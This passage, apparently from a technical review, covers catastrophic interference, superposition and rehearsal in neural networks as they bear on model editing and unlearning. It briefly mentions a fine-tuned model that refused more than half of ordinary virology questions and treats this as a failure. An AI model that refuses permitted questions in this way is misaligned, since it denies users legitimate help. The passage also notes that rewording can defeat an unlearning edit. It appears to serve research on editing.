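The overlap that spreads damage also extends an edit to paraphrases. If a paraphrase has an unrelated sparse code, the edit changes its output by only about 2% as much as it changes the output for the original wording. For example, a model edited to place the Space Needle in Paris might still place "the tower built for the 1962 World's Fair" in Seattle. If an unlearning edit misses paraphrases in this way, anyone who rewords the question can still get the hazardous knowledge.

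Kanerva's memory can generalise because similar addresses activate many of the same locations. In one demonstration, it stored nine copies of a picture of a circle, each with 20% noise. Given a tenth noisy copy, it returned a much cleaner circle, and feeding that back in produced a nearly perfect one. The nine copies had merged into a prototype. An editor could hardly have changed the response to one copy without changing the responses to the others.

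A net that must tolerate inexact cues can store fewer pairs. By Willshaw's more exact calculation, a net with a million lines on each side stores 2.0 billion pairs if every cue is perfect. If half the right lines in each cue are missing and an equal number of wrong lines are active, the messages need 32 active lines instead of 17, and the net can store only 120 million pairs.

The best code for editing would give a fact's paraphrases and consequences nearly the same active units and its harmless neighbours different ones. Sparseness alone does not produce such a code, because a method such as activation sharpening, which connectionists used to make codes sparser, concentrates activity in a few units whether or not the right items share them. Even when average overlap is low, an edit can therefore miss some of the fact's paraphrases and consequences, or damage the few neighbours whose codes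 happen to be close.

### Superposition

Kanerva's memory has far more units than input dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) instead studies networks that have too few dimensions for what they represent. A feature here is a property of the input, such as being written in French, that the network represents as a direction in its activation space. Superposition means storing more features than there are dimensions, along directions that are not quite perpendicular.

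High-dimensional spaces can hold many nearly orthogonal directions. The cosine of two random directions in d dimensions is a sum of d products, each about 1/d in size and equally likely to be positive or negative. Most of the sum cancels, leaving a typical size of 1/√d. For d = 4,096, a common width for models with seven billion weights, that is 0.016. Even among a million random directions, the most similar pair would have a cosine of only about 0.11.

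Whether the network can use so many features depends on how many are active at once, because inactive features add no noise. If m features are active with a strength of 1, a later layer that reads the direction of another feature picks up noise of about √(m/d). When d is 4,000, 40 active features produce noise of about 0.1, which is easy to tell from a real signal of 1. With 4,000 active features, the noise is about 1, as large as the signal.

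Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to squeeze a list of features x into fewer dimensions and then recover it:

recovered x = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

The off-diagonal entries of WᵀW measure the interference between features. ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0, which removes negative interference, and a slightly negative bias b cancels small amounts of positive interference. Without the ReLU, the network gains nothing by storing more features than it has dimensions. With the ReLU, the number of features it stored depended on how rarely they were active. Given five features of unequal importance and two dimensions, the network stored only the two most important if the features were usually active. When five equally important features were each active 5% of the time, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

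Two features can share a single dimension by pointing in opposite directions, but the network fails when both are active. If each is independently active on 1% of inputs, storing the second feature helps on about one input in 100, while both are active on only one in 10,000. As the features become rarer, the benefit falls in proportion to their frequency and the failures fall with its square, so sharing a dimension is worthwhile for rare features.

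### Sparse features in dense activations

A transformer can have sparse features and dense activations at the same time. If 40 features out of a million are active, and each one's direction spreads over all 4,096 dimensions, their sum will have almost no zero entries. Any two inputs may still have few features in common, even though counting active units would suggest that every input interferes with every other. The k/n rule therefore applies here to the list of features, not to the raw activations. Superposition doesn't require making the activations themselves sparse or training the transformer to keep different domains in separate units.

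Two items in such a model can overlap because they share features and because crowding makes their other features align by chance. Suppose that each item activates 40 features equally. If they share 10, their cosine is about 0.25. Chance alignment adds or subtracts about 0.016, even when the items share no features. An edit should therefore spread strongly to related material through shared features, and faintly to everything else through crowding. The coefficients that Hu and colleagues measured, which peak at zero and have long tails, fit this description. Removing the crowding would improve locality without reducing generalisation, but removing the shared features would also stop the edit from reaching paraphrases.

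The estimate of 0.016 assumes random directions, but the directions in a trained network are not random. Overlap does the most harm between features that are often active together. The toy networks placed these correlated features at right angles when there was room. With less room they placed them side by side, and with still less they merged them into one direction, which preserved the features' sum but lost their difference. Features that never occurred together tended to interfere, especially by pointing in opposite directions. The arrangement also depended on how often each feature occurred. When Elhage and colleagues made one feature in the pentagon rarer, the others moved into its space.

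If large models do the same, safety edits face several difficulties. Changes to the later layers cannot remove a hazardous feature and keep a harmless one that the model has merged with it. Features that share a direction with the target may come from subjects that never appear alongside it, so a tester would have little reason to check them. Knowledge that is rare in the training text, as the details of weapons presumably are, would share directions with other features more than most knowledge does. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how far their results apply to real networks.

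### Interference weights

Crowding affects the connections between features as well as the features themselves. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) calls this effect on connections weight superposition. Its model compresses 100 features into 20 dimensions using a matrix with 2,000 entries. The matrix determines 10,000 effective connections, or virtual weights, one from each input feature to each output feature. Training cannot set 10,000 virtual weights independently with 2,000 numbers, so some of them are by-products of the others.

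These by-products are interference weights. Olah and colleagues consider two definitions. Under the first, interference is the difference between a virtual weight and its ideal value in a network that has no need to compress its features. Under the second, a virtual weight is interference if removing it does not raise the loss. When they trained two networks from different random starts, the useful weights were positive in both, but the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. In a more realistic toy model, with 128 features in 16 dimensions, useful and interference weights overlapped in size, so discarding the small ones would not separate them. They describe their note as very preliminary and think analyses of alignment can probably ignore interference weights, but say this needs serious scrutiny.

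Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, looked for interference weights in a trained transformer. Their model has one layer, a 256-dimensional residual stream, a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and 2.9 million parameters. They trained it on about 98 million tokens of English text and computer code. To get interpretable units, they replaced the MLP layer with a transcoder, a second network that approximates the layer's output using 4,096 features, only a few of which are active at a time. They then calculated every virtual weight between tokens, positions, features and output scores, about 331 million in all.

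They gave virtual weights two kinds of score. Effectiveness estimates how much removing the weight would change the model's output probabilities, averaged over 537 million tokens of text. Helpfulness is the average rise in the loss when the weight is removed, so a harmful weight has a negative score. Helpfulness takes a lot of computation, and they measured it only for samples of the weights.

For example, the model reads the word ACETYLCHOLINE in pieces, and after the piece "IN" it should predict "E". But on the direct path from the current token to the output scores, the largest virtual weight from "IN" favours "utions". That piece never follows "IN" in the training set, so the weight can only make predictions worse. It does little damage because the rest of the model pushes the score for "utions" back down. The weight is about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from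 "IN".

Many virtual weights have almost no effect on ordinary text. Removing the least effective 70% raised the loss by about 0.01 nats, a 1% rise in perplexity. Removing 85% raised it by 0.07 nats. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, about 48% were helpful on average, and their combined benefit was 13 times the combined harm of the harmful ones. The most effective weights were overwhelmingly helpful. Turner and colleagues explain that training exerts strong pressure to correct a weight that often affects the output and little pressure to correct one that seldom does.

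This suggests how edits could cause damage far from their target. The weight from "IN" to "utions" is large, and only the other contributions keep it from affecting the output. An edit might let it do so by weakening those contributions or by moving the activations into combinations that are rare in the training text. Edits also create new interference weights. The smallest change to a matrix, a rank-one update, alters the connection between any two features by the product of the first feature's overlap with the edited key and the second feature's overlap with the change in output. For random directions in 256 dimensions, each overlap is about 1/16, so a typical unintended change is 1/256 of the intended one, but it occurs on millions of connections.

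Silent connections might become active after an edit, but this is an inference that Turner and colleagues did not test. They measured an unedited model on text like its training data. They also note that removing a single virtual weight does not correspond to any edit of the model's real parameters, because every real parameter contributes to many virtual weights. The nearest evidence concerns unusual inputs. In the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, vulnerability to small, deliberately harmful changes in the input more than tripled as superposition formed, so interference that is harmless on ordinary inputs can matter on others. One could test the inference by editing the one-layer model and measuring the effectiveness of its virtual weights again, including on text that is rare in its training data.

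## Small-network experiments on forgetting

In a linear memory, anyone who knows the keys can calculate the interference. A network with a hidden layer (units between the inputs and the outputs) forms its own internal codes as it learns, so nobody knows how much those codes overlap until training is over. Connectionists therefore measured interference by training a small network on one set of items, then on a second set, and testing it on the first set again.

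### The ones and the twos

Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen published the best-known small-network experiment on forgetting in 1989. They trained a network to do simple arithmetic using backpropagation, the standard method for computing how the loss changes with each weight in a multilayer network. *Is There "Catastrophic Interference" in Connectionist Networks?* (Hetherington and Seidenberg, 1989) describes the network, which had 28 input units, 50 hidden units and 24 output units. Each digit of a problem had 12 input units. Three neighbouring units were active for any digit, so consecutive digits shared two active units. The other four input units represented the operation. The output units used the same code for the two digits of the answer.

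McCloskey and Cohen found what they called catastrophic interference when they trained the network on two sets of addition facts, one after the other. They first trained it on 17 "ones" facts, such as 1 + 5 and 8 + 1, until it got all of them right. They then trained it only on 17 "twos" facts, such as 2 + 5, and kept testing it on the ones. Its accuracy on the ones fell from 100% to 57% after one run through the twos and to 30% after a second. It was down to 20% by the fifth run, 1% by the tenth, and zero by the fifteenth.

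Hetherington and Seidenberg repeated the experiment with 16 problems in each set. Over five simulations, the average number of correct answers on the ones fell from 16 to 8.6 after one run through the twos and to 2.8 after five runs. Networks with 13 or 25 hidden units gave much the same result as the one with 50, so a shortage of hidden units did not cause the forgetting.

The digit code may explain why the damage was so severe. If one unit is active for the plus sign, each problem has seven active inputs, and 1 + 5 and 2 + 5 share six of them, an overlap of 0.86. A network trained only on the ones problems will probably answer 2 + 5 with something close to 6, and training then moves that answer to 7. If the hidden layer preserves the overlap, the answer to 1 + 5 also moves 86% of the way from 6 to 7, so the network gets it wrong.

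### Old cues with new answers

People forget much more gradually. In 1959 Jean Barnes and Benton Underwood had volunteers learn a list that paired nonsense syllables with adjectives, such as "dax" with "regal". The volunteers then learned a second list that paired the same syllables with new adjectives, and their memory of the first list declined slowly as they practised. McCloskey and Cohen trained a network on a task modelled on this one, and its memory of the first list collapsed as abruptly as its arithmetic had.

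Giving an old input a new output is the hardest case because interference equals overlap times the size of the change, and both are large. The syllable is the same in both lists, so the overlap is 1 unless another part of the input identifies the list. Without that signal, the network cannot store the new word and keep the old one. French similarly notes in the workshop report *Catastrophic interference in connectionist networks* that forgetting is worst when high overlap in the hidden layers coincides with a large output error.

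A factual edit is a case of this kind because it gives an old key a new value. The edit is meant to replace the old answer, so the unintended damage is to items that have nearly the same key but should keep their old values.

Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, studied recognition, the human ability to tell items on a studied list from new ones. He used encoder networks, which learn to reproduce their input at the output, and counted an item as recognised if the network reproduced it well. When he trained the networks on one item after another, as people study a list, they rapidly forgot items they had learned well. With more training, their ability to tell studied items from new ones either declined or rose and then fell, whereas people improve with more study.

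The contrast between people and networks has exceptions. Brashers-Krug et al. (1995), in *Catastrophic Interference in Human Motor Learning*, found that people learning a movement task showed catastrophic interference under some conditions but seemed immune to it under others.

### Savings: is the old knowledge gone?

A network that gives a wrong answer may still hold some trace of the right one in its weights. Hetherington and Seidenberg tested for this by measuring savings, the speed-up in relearning something that seems forgotten, which Hermann Ebbinghaus had devised as a measure of human memory in 1885. If training on the twos had erased the ones completely, the network should relearn the ones no faster than it learns a new set of similar difficulty.

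One network trained on the ones for 40 runs, then on the twos for 40 runs, and finally on the ones and a new set, the threes, together. In the first 25 runs of the last stage, it made significantly fewer errors on the ones than on the threes. The two sets were equally difficult for a control network that learned both from scratch, so the first network had retained some trace of the ones.

With retraining, correct answers on the ones rose from 12.5% to 86.3% after three runs and to 97.5% after five. Hetherington and Seidenberg also report that the network did about as well on the threes during those five runs, although it had never seen them. Most of the early recovery therefore probably came from general skill at addition, which the twos had helped to teach, and only the later gap between the ones and the threes is evidence of savings. Similarly, when someone retrains a language model to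 test whether unlearning removed its knowledge, fast relearning is evidence that some of the knowledge remained only if the model learns comparable new material more slowly.

Hetherington and Seidenberg concluded that the catastrophic forgetting depended on training in strict blocks, which is not how children learn arithmetic, and that a few reminders of the ones facts would largely prevent it. Later experiments showed that forgetting is sometimes more severe, and some networks take a long time to relearn what they have lost. The same can happen in rats. In one timing experiment, rats learned to expect food after 40 seconds, then after 8 seconds, then after 40 seconds again, and they took as long to learn the 40-second interval the second time as the first. Rats that had learned both intervals together could later switch back quickly.

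### Activation sharpening and the overlap claim

The cognitive scientist Robert French argued in *Using Semi-Distributed Representations to Overcome Catastrophic Forgetting in Connectionist Networks* (1991) that catastrophic forgetting is a direct consequence of the overlap of distributed representations, and that reducing the overlap would reduce the forgetting. A look-up table forgets nothing but cannot generalise, while a fully distributed network generalises well but forgets catastrophically. French wanted representations between these extremes, with a few highly active hidden units for each item.

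His method, activation sharpening, adds an extra step to backpropagation. For each training example, the program does the following:

1. It feeds the input forward to the hidden layer and records the activation of each hidden unit.
2. It picks the k most active units and raises each activation A to A + α(1 − A). It lowers the activation of every other unit to A − αA. With α = 0.2, a unit at 0.6 rises to 0.68 if it is among the k most active, and a unit at 0.5 that is not falls to 0.4.
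3. It treats the difference between the old and new activations as an error and adjusts the weights from the input to the hidden layer to reduce it.
4. It runs the input through the whole network and applies ordinary backpropagation to the error at the output.

Repeating these steps many times turns a code spread over all the hidden units into one concentrated on k of them. This protects old items because backpropagation changes each weight in proportion to the activation of the unit it comes from. The outgoing weights of a nearly inactive hidden unit barely change, so a new item mainly disturbs old items that rely on the same highly active units.

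French tested sharpening on a network with eight input, eight hidden and eight output units. The network learned eleven associations and then a twelfth. He then tested it on one of the original eleven, which it invariably got badly wrong at first, and counted the training cycles it needed to relearn that association. Without sharpening, it needed an average of 330 cycles over twenty simulations, even though he capped each simulation at 500 cycles. Sharpening one unit reduced the average to 81 cycles, and sharpening two reduced it to fewer than 60. The average rose to 175 with three units sharpened and to 326 with four, almost as many as without sharpening.

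Two units worked best partly because one active unit out of eight gives only eight possible codes, so some of the twelve associations must share a unit. Two active units give 28 codes. French suggests sharpening the smallest number of units that gives more codes than there are items.

The number of relearning cycles rose and fell with the overlap of the eleven original codes, which supports his claim, but his measure of overlap depends on how active the hidden units are as well as how similar the codes are. For each hidden unit he took the smaller of the two activations, then averaged over all the units. In his example, the codes (0.2, 0.1, 0.9, 0.1) and (0.2, 0, 1, 0.2) have an overlap of 0.3, but their cosine similarity is 0.99. If every item used the same single hidden unit out of eight, his measure would be at most 0.125, although the items would have identical codes. Sharpening can therefore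 lower this measure just by making the hidden layer less active. Lower activity also makes each training step disturb old items less, but the network then needs more steps to learn the new item. The experiment would be stronger evidence for the claim if he had also shown that sharpening lowered the cosine similarity.

Here too, success meant that the network relearned the old association faster, but it still failed the first test. For someone editing a deployed model, that first failure is the damage that matters. French also notes that a standard network forgets an association just as quickly after being trained on it 1,000 times as after 100.

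French expected sharpening to reduce a network's ability to generalise, because it forces the input through a narrower code. At the workshop, the psychologist Stephan Lewandowsky reported simulations in which sharpening did not harm generalisation. According to French's report, generalisation suffered only with methods that made each hidden unit respond to a narrower range of inputs. The report also describes a more serious limitation of sharpening. It did not work for large sets of items, because concentrated codes allow too few distinct patterns.

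### Kortge's alternative: blame the learning rule

Kortge (1990), in *Episodic Memory in Connectionist Networks*, argued that forgetting came from the learning rule, not the architecture. Ordinary training moves the weights in the direction that reduces the current error fastest. But half of all possible directions reduce it to some extent, so a learning rule can use one that also preserves what the network learned earlier.

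His rule uses the part of the input that is new to the network. An encoder reproduces familiar patterns accurately, so whatever it fails to reproduce is probably unfamiliar. Kortge subtracts the output from the input to get a "novelty vector", and feeds that vector through the first layer of weights to get another for the hidden units. The weight changes then use these vectors in place of the actual activations:

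change in weight = learning rate × error signal × novelty of the sending unit

Suppose an encoder with no hidden layer has learned to reproduce k2 = (0.6, 0.8), one of the two keys from the linear memory, with the smallest possible weights. Given the other key, k1 = (1, 0), which is new to it, the encoder returns (0.36, 0.48), so the novelty vector is (0.64, −0.48). This vector is perpendicular to k2, so training along it does not affect the old item. It also points in the same direction as (1, −0.75), which ROME calculates from its store of old keys. Kortge's rule needs no such store because it calculates the direction from the network's own errors.

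Kortge compared the novelty rule with backpropagation on encoders with 32 inputs, 16 hidden units and 32 outputs. Each network learned 15 random patterns, one at a time, in a single pass. The novelty rule caused less forgetting, but both rules improved so much in larger networks that he thought interference might nearly disappear with either.

The rules differed more when the patterns resembled each other. Kortge made these patterns by flipping each entry of one prototype with 25% probability, which gives any two an average cosine similarity of 0.25. Backpropagation now caused considerable forgetting, and making the network four or eight times as wide did not reduce it. The novelty rule still caused very little. This agrees with the distinction between crowding, which extra width reduces, and shared features, which keep patterns similar in a network of any size.

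Kortge and French disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Kortge starts from the fact that perpendicular inputs do not interfere, so interference still requires overlap. His results show that overlapping items can survive if weight changes are limited to the new part of each input. But his lists had 15 patterns in 32 dimensions, which left many directions that no old pattern used. Once the old patterns span every dimension, no part of a new input is entirely new, as in the example with three keys in two dimensions. Kortge's rule also needs a network trained to reproduce its input, since otherwise the output error does not show which parts of the input are unfamiliar.

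Kortge observes that interference and generalisation both arise when one pattern affects another, and that the task determines whether the effect is welcome.

### Structured tasks and pretrained networks

The networks described so far started with random weights and learned a few items. Either the items had little in common, or training in blocks hid the structure they shared. Brousse and Smolensky (1989), in *Virtual memories and Massive Generalization in Connectionist Combinatorial Learning*, suspected that interference would be much milder in "combinatorial" domains, where items consist of reusable parts. They trained encoders on strings of letters, representing each letter in each position by a random pattern of bits. After learning 50 six-letter strings, a network could reproduce about 10,000 strings it had never seen.

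The network could also learn many more items while still getting every original item right. Brousse and Smolensky call such an item a "virtual memory" if the network gets it wrong at first. Counting only those that took fewer than about five training trials, they estimated that there were about 2.8 million. The structure of the strings mattered. With four-letter strings, virtual memories were 7 to 12 times as common among new strings as among random patterns of bits.

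The virtual memories make up less than 1% of the about 309 million possible six-letter strings. The definition also concerns one new string at a time, so the count does not show that the network could learn a million new strings in succession.

In 1993 Ken McRae and Phil Hetherington reported that pretraining can eliminate catastrophic interference. They trained a network on a random sample of items from a structured domain, then taught it new items from the same domain in sequence. Learning the new items no longer erased the old ones, as measured by savings, the reduction in training needed to relearn them.

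There are two explanations for why prior learning reduces forgetting. One is that a network that has learned the regularities of a domain already handles new items almost correctly, so its weights need only small changes. The other, which Hetherington gave at French's workshop, is that prior knowledge leads the network to give new items more distinct internal codes, so they overlap less than in an untrained network. In the overlap formula, the first explanation implies a smaller change and the second implies less overlap. A safety edit that contradicts what the model knows needs a large change however much pretraining the model has had, so pretraining reduces the forgetting it causes only if the second explanation is at least partly right.

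Language models resemble these networks much more than they resemble McCloskey and Cohen's. Their weights already fit an enormous body of text before an edit begins, and language is the standard example of a domain built from reusable parts. *Effect of scale on catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* reports a similar benefit in modern systems, where large pretrained transformers and image networks resist forgetting much better than networks trained from scratch. This advantage increases as the model and its pretraining data grow. Pretraining has not solved the problem in general, though. Van de Ven and colleagues still describe deep networks as almost completely unable to learn continually the way people do.

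The reassuring experiments also left out the hardest case, in which new training contradicts old training. This couldn't happen in Brousse and Smolensky's networks, because the correct output for every string was the string itself. A safety edit usually creates an exception, as when a model must refuse one question about viruses but answer a similar one. Hetherington and Seidenberg give an example of the same kind from a model that had learned to pronounce 2,897 English words. They trained it 20 times on PINT, which breaks the pattern of TINT, and the error on TINT rose. Two more trials on TINT brought its error below the original level. So learning an exception still caused interference in a well-trained network with a structured task, although the damage was easy to repair.

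### Catastrophic remembering

A network can also fail while performing well on old items. Noel and Amanda Sharkey described such a failure in 1995 and called it catastrophic remembering. An encoder can learn so many patterns that it learns the general rule behind the task, which is to copy the input to the output. It then reproduces every pattern perfectly, old or new. Since accurate reproduction is the only sign that a pattern is old, the network can no longer distinguish old patterns from new ones.

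A network that simply copied every input would show no forgetting. Brousse and Smolensky guarded against such copying by using fewer hidden units than inputs. They also found that their networks reproduced new four-letter strings 23 to 52 times as often as random bit patterns, so the networks had learned something about letters rather than a rule for copying any input.

Safety training can fail in a similar way. A model that learns to refuse every biology question will pass any test that contains only hazardous ones. The fine-tuned model that refused more than half of the ordinary virology questions had partly failed in this way.

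### What toy networks can show

With a small network, a researcher can test every item after every change and repeat the experiment from new starting weights, which is enough to refute a general claim. McCloskey and Cohen showed that a network can lose everything it has learned even with plenty of hidden units, and Kortge showed that the direction in which backpropagation changes the weights is part of the reason. Researchers can also use small networks to separate causes that occur together in a large model. Kortge, for example, varied pattern similarity and network width independently.

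The rates of forgetting are much less informative, because they depend on details of the set-up. Kortge found far less forgetting than Ratcliff had, even with ordinary backpropagation. He attributed this partly to larger starting weights and partly to centring activations on zero, since activations that run from 0 to 1 make unrelated patterns overlap. When he reduced the starting weights, discrimination rose and fell with training, much as Ratcliff had reported. Hetherington and Seidenberg describe simulations like theirs as single points in a huge space of possible models, and doubt that toy problems can reveal general principles.

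Remedies also tend to fail as networks and tasks grow. Before he developed sharpening, French and his colleague Terry Jones tried giving connections different learning rates, which French reports worked on very small networks but not on larger ones. Sharpening also failed on large sets of items. We therefore can't use McCloskey and Cohen's percentages to predict how much a language model will lose after an edit. The relationships that recur across these designs are better candidates for testing in large models: similar items suffer most, contradictory outputs do more harm than consistent ones, and extra width does little for items that are meaningfully similar.

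## Small-network experiments on rehearsal and recovery

Hetherington and Seidenberg expected that a few reminders of the ones facts would have kept McCloskey and Cohen's network from forgetting them. Connectionists call such reminders rehearsal, or replay. The network retrains on some old items while it learns new ones. Later researchers worked out which old items to choose and how a network can rehearse when the old items are no longer available.

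### Choosing what to rehearse

The basic procedure adds one step to ordinary training:

1. The program updates the weights once on the new item.
2. It takes one or more old items from a store and updates the weights once on each.
3. It tests the new item and stops if the output is close enough to the target. Otherwise it goes back to the first step.

Ratcliff had tried rehearsing only the most recently learned items. In 1995 Anthony Robins repeated those experiments and developed more effective schemes. One that worked very well, sweep rehearsal, draws a new random sample of old items on every pass, so each pass is short and all the old items are rehearsed over many passes.

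The linear memory shows why changing the sample helps. A fixed sample protects only its own items and their linear combinations, as a fixed retain set does. If the sample keeps changing and the steps are small, the updates average out to roughly what training on the whole store would produce. The more often the program draws an item, the more that item counts in the loss.

### Teaching a network about penguins

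Also in 1995, James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly examined what a single exception does to related knowledge. They used a network that Rumelhart had designed to learn simple facts about plants and animals, such as robins, canaries, salmon and oaks. Given a name and a relation, such as "robin" and "can", the network should switch on the output units for "grow", "move" and "fly". Each name has its own input unit, so nothing in the input shows that a robin resembles a canary. After 500 passes through the facts, the network nevertheless gave the two birds similar internal codes, because they require similar answers.

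This overlap helps the network answer questions it wasn't trained on. If it learns that a sparrow is a bird, with the old facts mixed into training, it can also say what a sparrow has and can do, and it is right wherever the answer is the same for the robin and the canary.

McClelland and colleagues then taught the network that a penguin is a bird that can swim but can't fly. In focused training, they presented only the penguin facts. The network learned these quickly, but it began to treat all animals, and to a lesser extent plants, as if they could swim and not fly. Its answers about other birds became much worse, but those about fish improved slightly because a fish can do everything a penguin can.

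In interleaved training, the network was trained on the penguin facts and the full set together. It needed more presentations of the penguin, but eventually learned the exception with almost no damage to its other knowledge. Interleaving also let it adjust its codes for similar concepts to accommodate the penguin, which is impossible in a linear memory with fixed keys.

The result for fish illustrates Kortge's point that the task determines whether such an effect is welcome. McClelland and colleagues averaged the error over all 15 questions about what things can do, so the small gain on fish offsets part of the loss on birds in their average.

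The more recent paper *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* also reports that a network learned categories better from interleaved examples than from blocks of one category at a time. With blocked training, the network's accuracy on the first category fell sharply while it trained on the second.

### Why the brain might need two memory systems

People can remember an event after one exposure, and learning that penguins can't fly doesn't make them forget that robins can. McClelland and colleagues argued that this requires two complementary memory systems. The neocortex, the brain's outer layer, holds general knowledge in overlapping codes. It has to learn in small steps because large ones would make its weights reflect the latest experience instead of the average of many. The hippocampus, deep in the brain, stores new events immediately in a sparse code that keeps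 similar events apart. It then replays them, for instance during sleep, so that the neocortex can absorb them gradually among other experiences.

The theory fits the effects of brain damage. People with damage to the hippocampal system struggle to learn new arbitrary associations but can still acquire skills, and they tend to lose recent memories more than old ones. In recordings from rats, hippocampal neurons that fired together during exploration tended to fire together again in later sleep. In 1995 there was little direct evidence that the hippocampus reinstates these patterns in the neocortex. Kumaran, Hassabis and McClelland (2016), in *Complementary Learning Systems Theory Updated*, still hold that any intelligent agent needs both a fast and a slow learning system.

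In *Pseudo-recurrent connectionist networks* (1997), French objected that slow transfer alone does not protect old knowledge, because the network can still forget it unless something keeps refreshing it. The overlap formula supports this objection, since many small steps on one item affect the others in the same proportions as one large step. French also pointed out that the old items are often no longer available. His example was his grandfather's kitchen table, which he remembered vividly although he had not seen it for twenty years and had seen thousands of other tables since.

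### Rehearsal without the old items

Robins had already proposed a solution, pseudorehearsal, which replaces the old items with pseudo-items. *Self-refreshing memory in artificial neural networks* (Ans, Rousset and colleagues, 2004) describes how to make them. Before the new training starts, the program feeds the network a random string of 0s and 1s and records the output. The input and output together form one pseudo-item. The program makes many of these and mixes them with the new items.

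A pseudo-item's output comes from the old weights, so it samples the function the network computed before the new training, even if the item resembles nothing the network has learned. With enough pseudo-items in the right parts of the input space, the network cannot change that function much without making errors on them.

The linear memory shows why it matters which inputs are rehearsed. Suppose it stores one item, k2 = (0.6, 0.8), with an output of 1. The smallest weights that do this are (0.6, 0.8). Training the memory to output 0 for k1 = (1, 0) changes the weights to (0, 0.8), and the output for k2 falls to 0.64. We could try to prevent this by rehearsing a pseudo-item made from the random input (0, 1), for which the old weights return 0.8. But the new weights also return 0.8 for this input, so rehearsing it leaves the output for k2 at 0.64. Other random inputs would move that output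 up or down. If the inputs point equally in all directions, these effects cancel out, and the best fit is again (0, 0.8). Rehearsing this kind of noise in a linear memory is therefore no better than making the smallest weight change that fits the new item.

A network with hidden units can change its function near the new item while keeping it nearly the same elsewhere, so random inputs can be more useful in such a network. Robins found that pseudorehearsal significantly reduced interference in standard multilayer networks.

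Ans and Rousset, in *Neural networks with a self-refreshing memory* (2000), made better pseudo-items with a method they call reverberation. Their network learns to reproduce its input as well as to give the right answer. To make a pseudo-item, they feed in noise and then feed each reproduction back in, five times over. This moves the noise towards patterns that reflect what the network has learned.

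In the linear example, an encoder that has learned only k2 turns the random input (0, 1) into (0.48, 0.64), which points in the same direction as k2. The old weights return 0.8 for (0.48, 0.64). The only weights that return 0.8 for this pseudo-item and 0 for k1 are (0, 1.25). These weights return exactly 1 for k2, so one reverberated pseudo-item protects the old item completely.

#### Keeping the old function in a second network

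The network's outputs change as it learns, so pseudo-items generated halfway through training would reflect some of the forgetting. An experimenter can generate a batch before training starts or keep the old function in a second network. French used a second network, the "final-storage area", to supply pseudo-items that an "early-processing area" learns together with each new item. The early-processing weights then replace those in final storage. Forgetting became gradual, and the network developed the semi-distributed codes that French had previously had to impose by activation sharpening.

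Ans and Rousset also used two networks, but knowledge passed between them only through pseudo-items. Each network had 14 input units, 40 hidden units and 6 output units. The first network learned 916 decimal sums and then 229 sums in octal notation, which counts in eights, so that 07 + 56 = 65. Two input units showed which system applied. Without rehearsal, the network forgot a large share of the decimal sums. When one pseudo-item followed every octal sum, its accuracy on the decimal sums dipped and then returned to 100%.

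They also tried a first task that conflicted more with octal addition, in which the network had to pick the larger digit in each position. Without rehearsal, forgetting was severe and immediate. With rehearsal, accuracy took longer to recover but again reached 100%. Without reverberation, however, the network could not learn the octal sums at all after either first task. Poor pseudo-items can thus prevent new learning as well as fail to protect what the network learned earlier.

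Preserving the old task also affected how well the network learned the new one. It learned octal addition faster after decimal addition than from scratch, and it solved more sums it had never seen. After learning to pick the larger digit, it did worse than from scratch on both measures. A language model may have the same difficulty learning an edit that contradicts preserved knowledge.

In another experiment, Ans and Rousset taught the first network 20 random associations, then discarded every pseudo-item that was too similar to any of them. The second network learned all 20 associations perfectly from the 12.7% of pseudo-items that remained. Pseudo-items can therefore pass on an association that is not visible in any of them. If a developer rehearsed a language model on its own output during unlearning, that output might preserve the forget set even after every mention of it had been filtered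 out.

Rehearsed items do not need to have the same form as the old material. Ans and colleagues extended the method to networks that learn sequences. Rehearsing unordered pseudo-items prevented catastrophic forgetting of the old sequences, but rehearsing made-up sequences did not.

### Rehearsing the most similar items

Even if all the old items are stored, rehearsing every one for each new fact would take too long. The overlap formula suggests rehearsing mainly the items most similar to the new one. Saxena, Shobe and McNaughton (2022) tested this on image classifiers in *Learning in deep neural networks and brains with similarity-weighted interleaved learning*.

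A network with one hidden layer first learned eight classes of clothing from Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small product photographs, and then a ninth class, boots. Sneakers and sandals were the closest classes to boots, measured by the cosine similarity between each class's average hidden activations. When the network trained on boots alone, its accuracy on those two classes fell faster than on trousers.

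Saxena and colleagues compared several ways of mixing in the old classes. The table gives accuracy on new photographs once training had levelled off, averaged over ten runs.

| Training | Images per pass | Boots | Sneakers and sandals | Other old classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boots alone | 6,000 | 100% | 1.3% | 3.0% |
| All old images | 54,000 | 93.3% | 88.2% | 83.7% |
| Small sample, all classes equal | 350 | 82.2% | 90.5% | 83.8% |
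| Small sample, old classes weighted by similarity | 350 | 93.6% | 90.6% | 83.5% |
| Small sample, same number of boots, old classes equal | 350 | 93.2% | 78.5% | 80.4% |

The similarity-weighted sample did as well as full rehearsal with 154 times fewer images per pass. It needed twice as many passes, so the total reduction was 77-fold. Similarity weighting accounts for only part of this reduction, since a sample of the same size with all classes equally represented protected the old classes just as well. That sample did worse only on boots, of which it contained few.

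The last two rows are the best test of the weighting, because those samples contained the same number of images and of boots. Shifting rehearsal towards sneakers and sandals raised accuracy on those two classes by 12 points. Average accuracy on the other old classes rose by 3 points, although they got fewer images.

The result also held for a six-layer convolutional network trained on colour photographs. Training only on cats impaired its recognition of dogs most and trucks least. With 2,400 images per pass, weighted by similarity, the network learned cats about as well as it did with all 45,000 images, and with no more interference. Learning cars took only 2,000 images per pass, because cars resembled three of the old classes and cats resembled five.

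*Humans and neural networks show similar patterns of transfer and interference* (2025) suggests why similar tasks interfere more. When a new task resembles an old one, a network tends to adapt its existing representations, which speeds up learning but corrupts them for the old task. It tends to form new representations for a dissimilar task, so it learns more slowly and forgets less.

Near neighbours therefore need the most protection, and cosine similarity measured before the new training can identify them. This matters when choosing a retain set for unlearning. But distant items need some protection too. In the first row of the table, the network lost nearly everything it had learned about trousers and shirts as well as sneakers. Similarity determined which classes the network forgot first, but it forgot all of them after enough training on boots alone.

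### Recovery of items that nobody rehearsed

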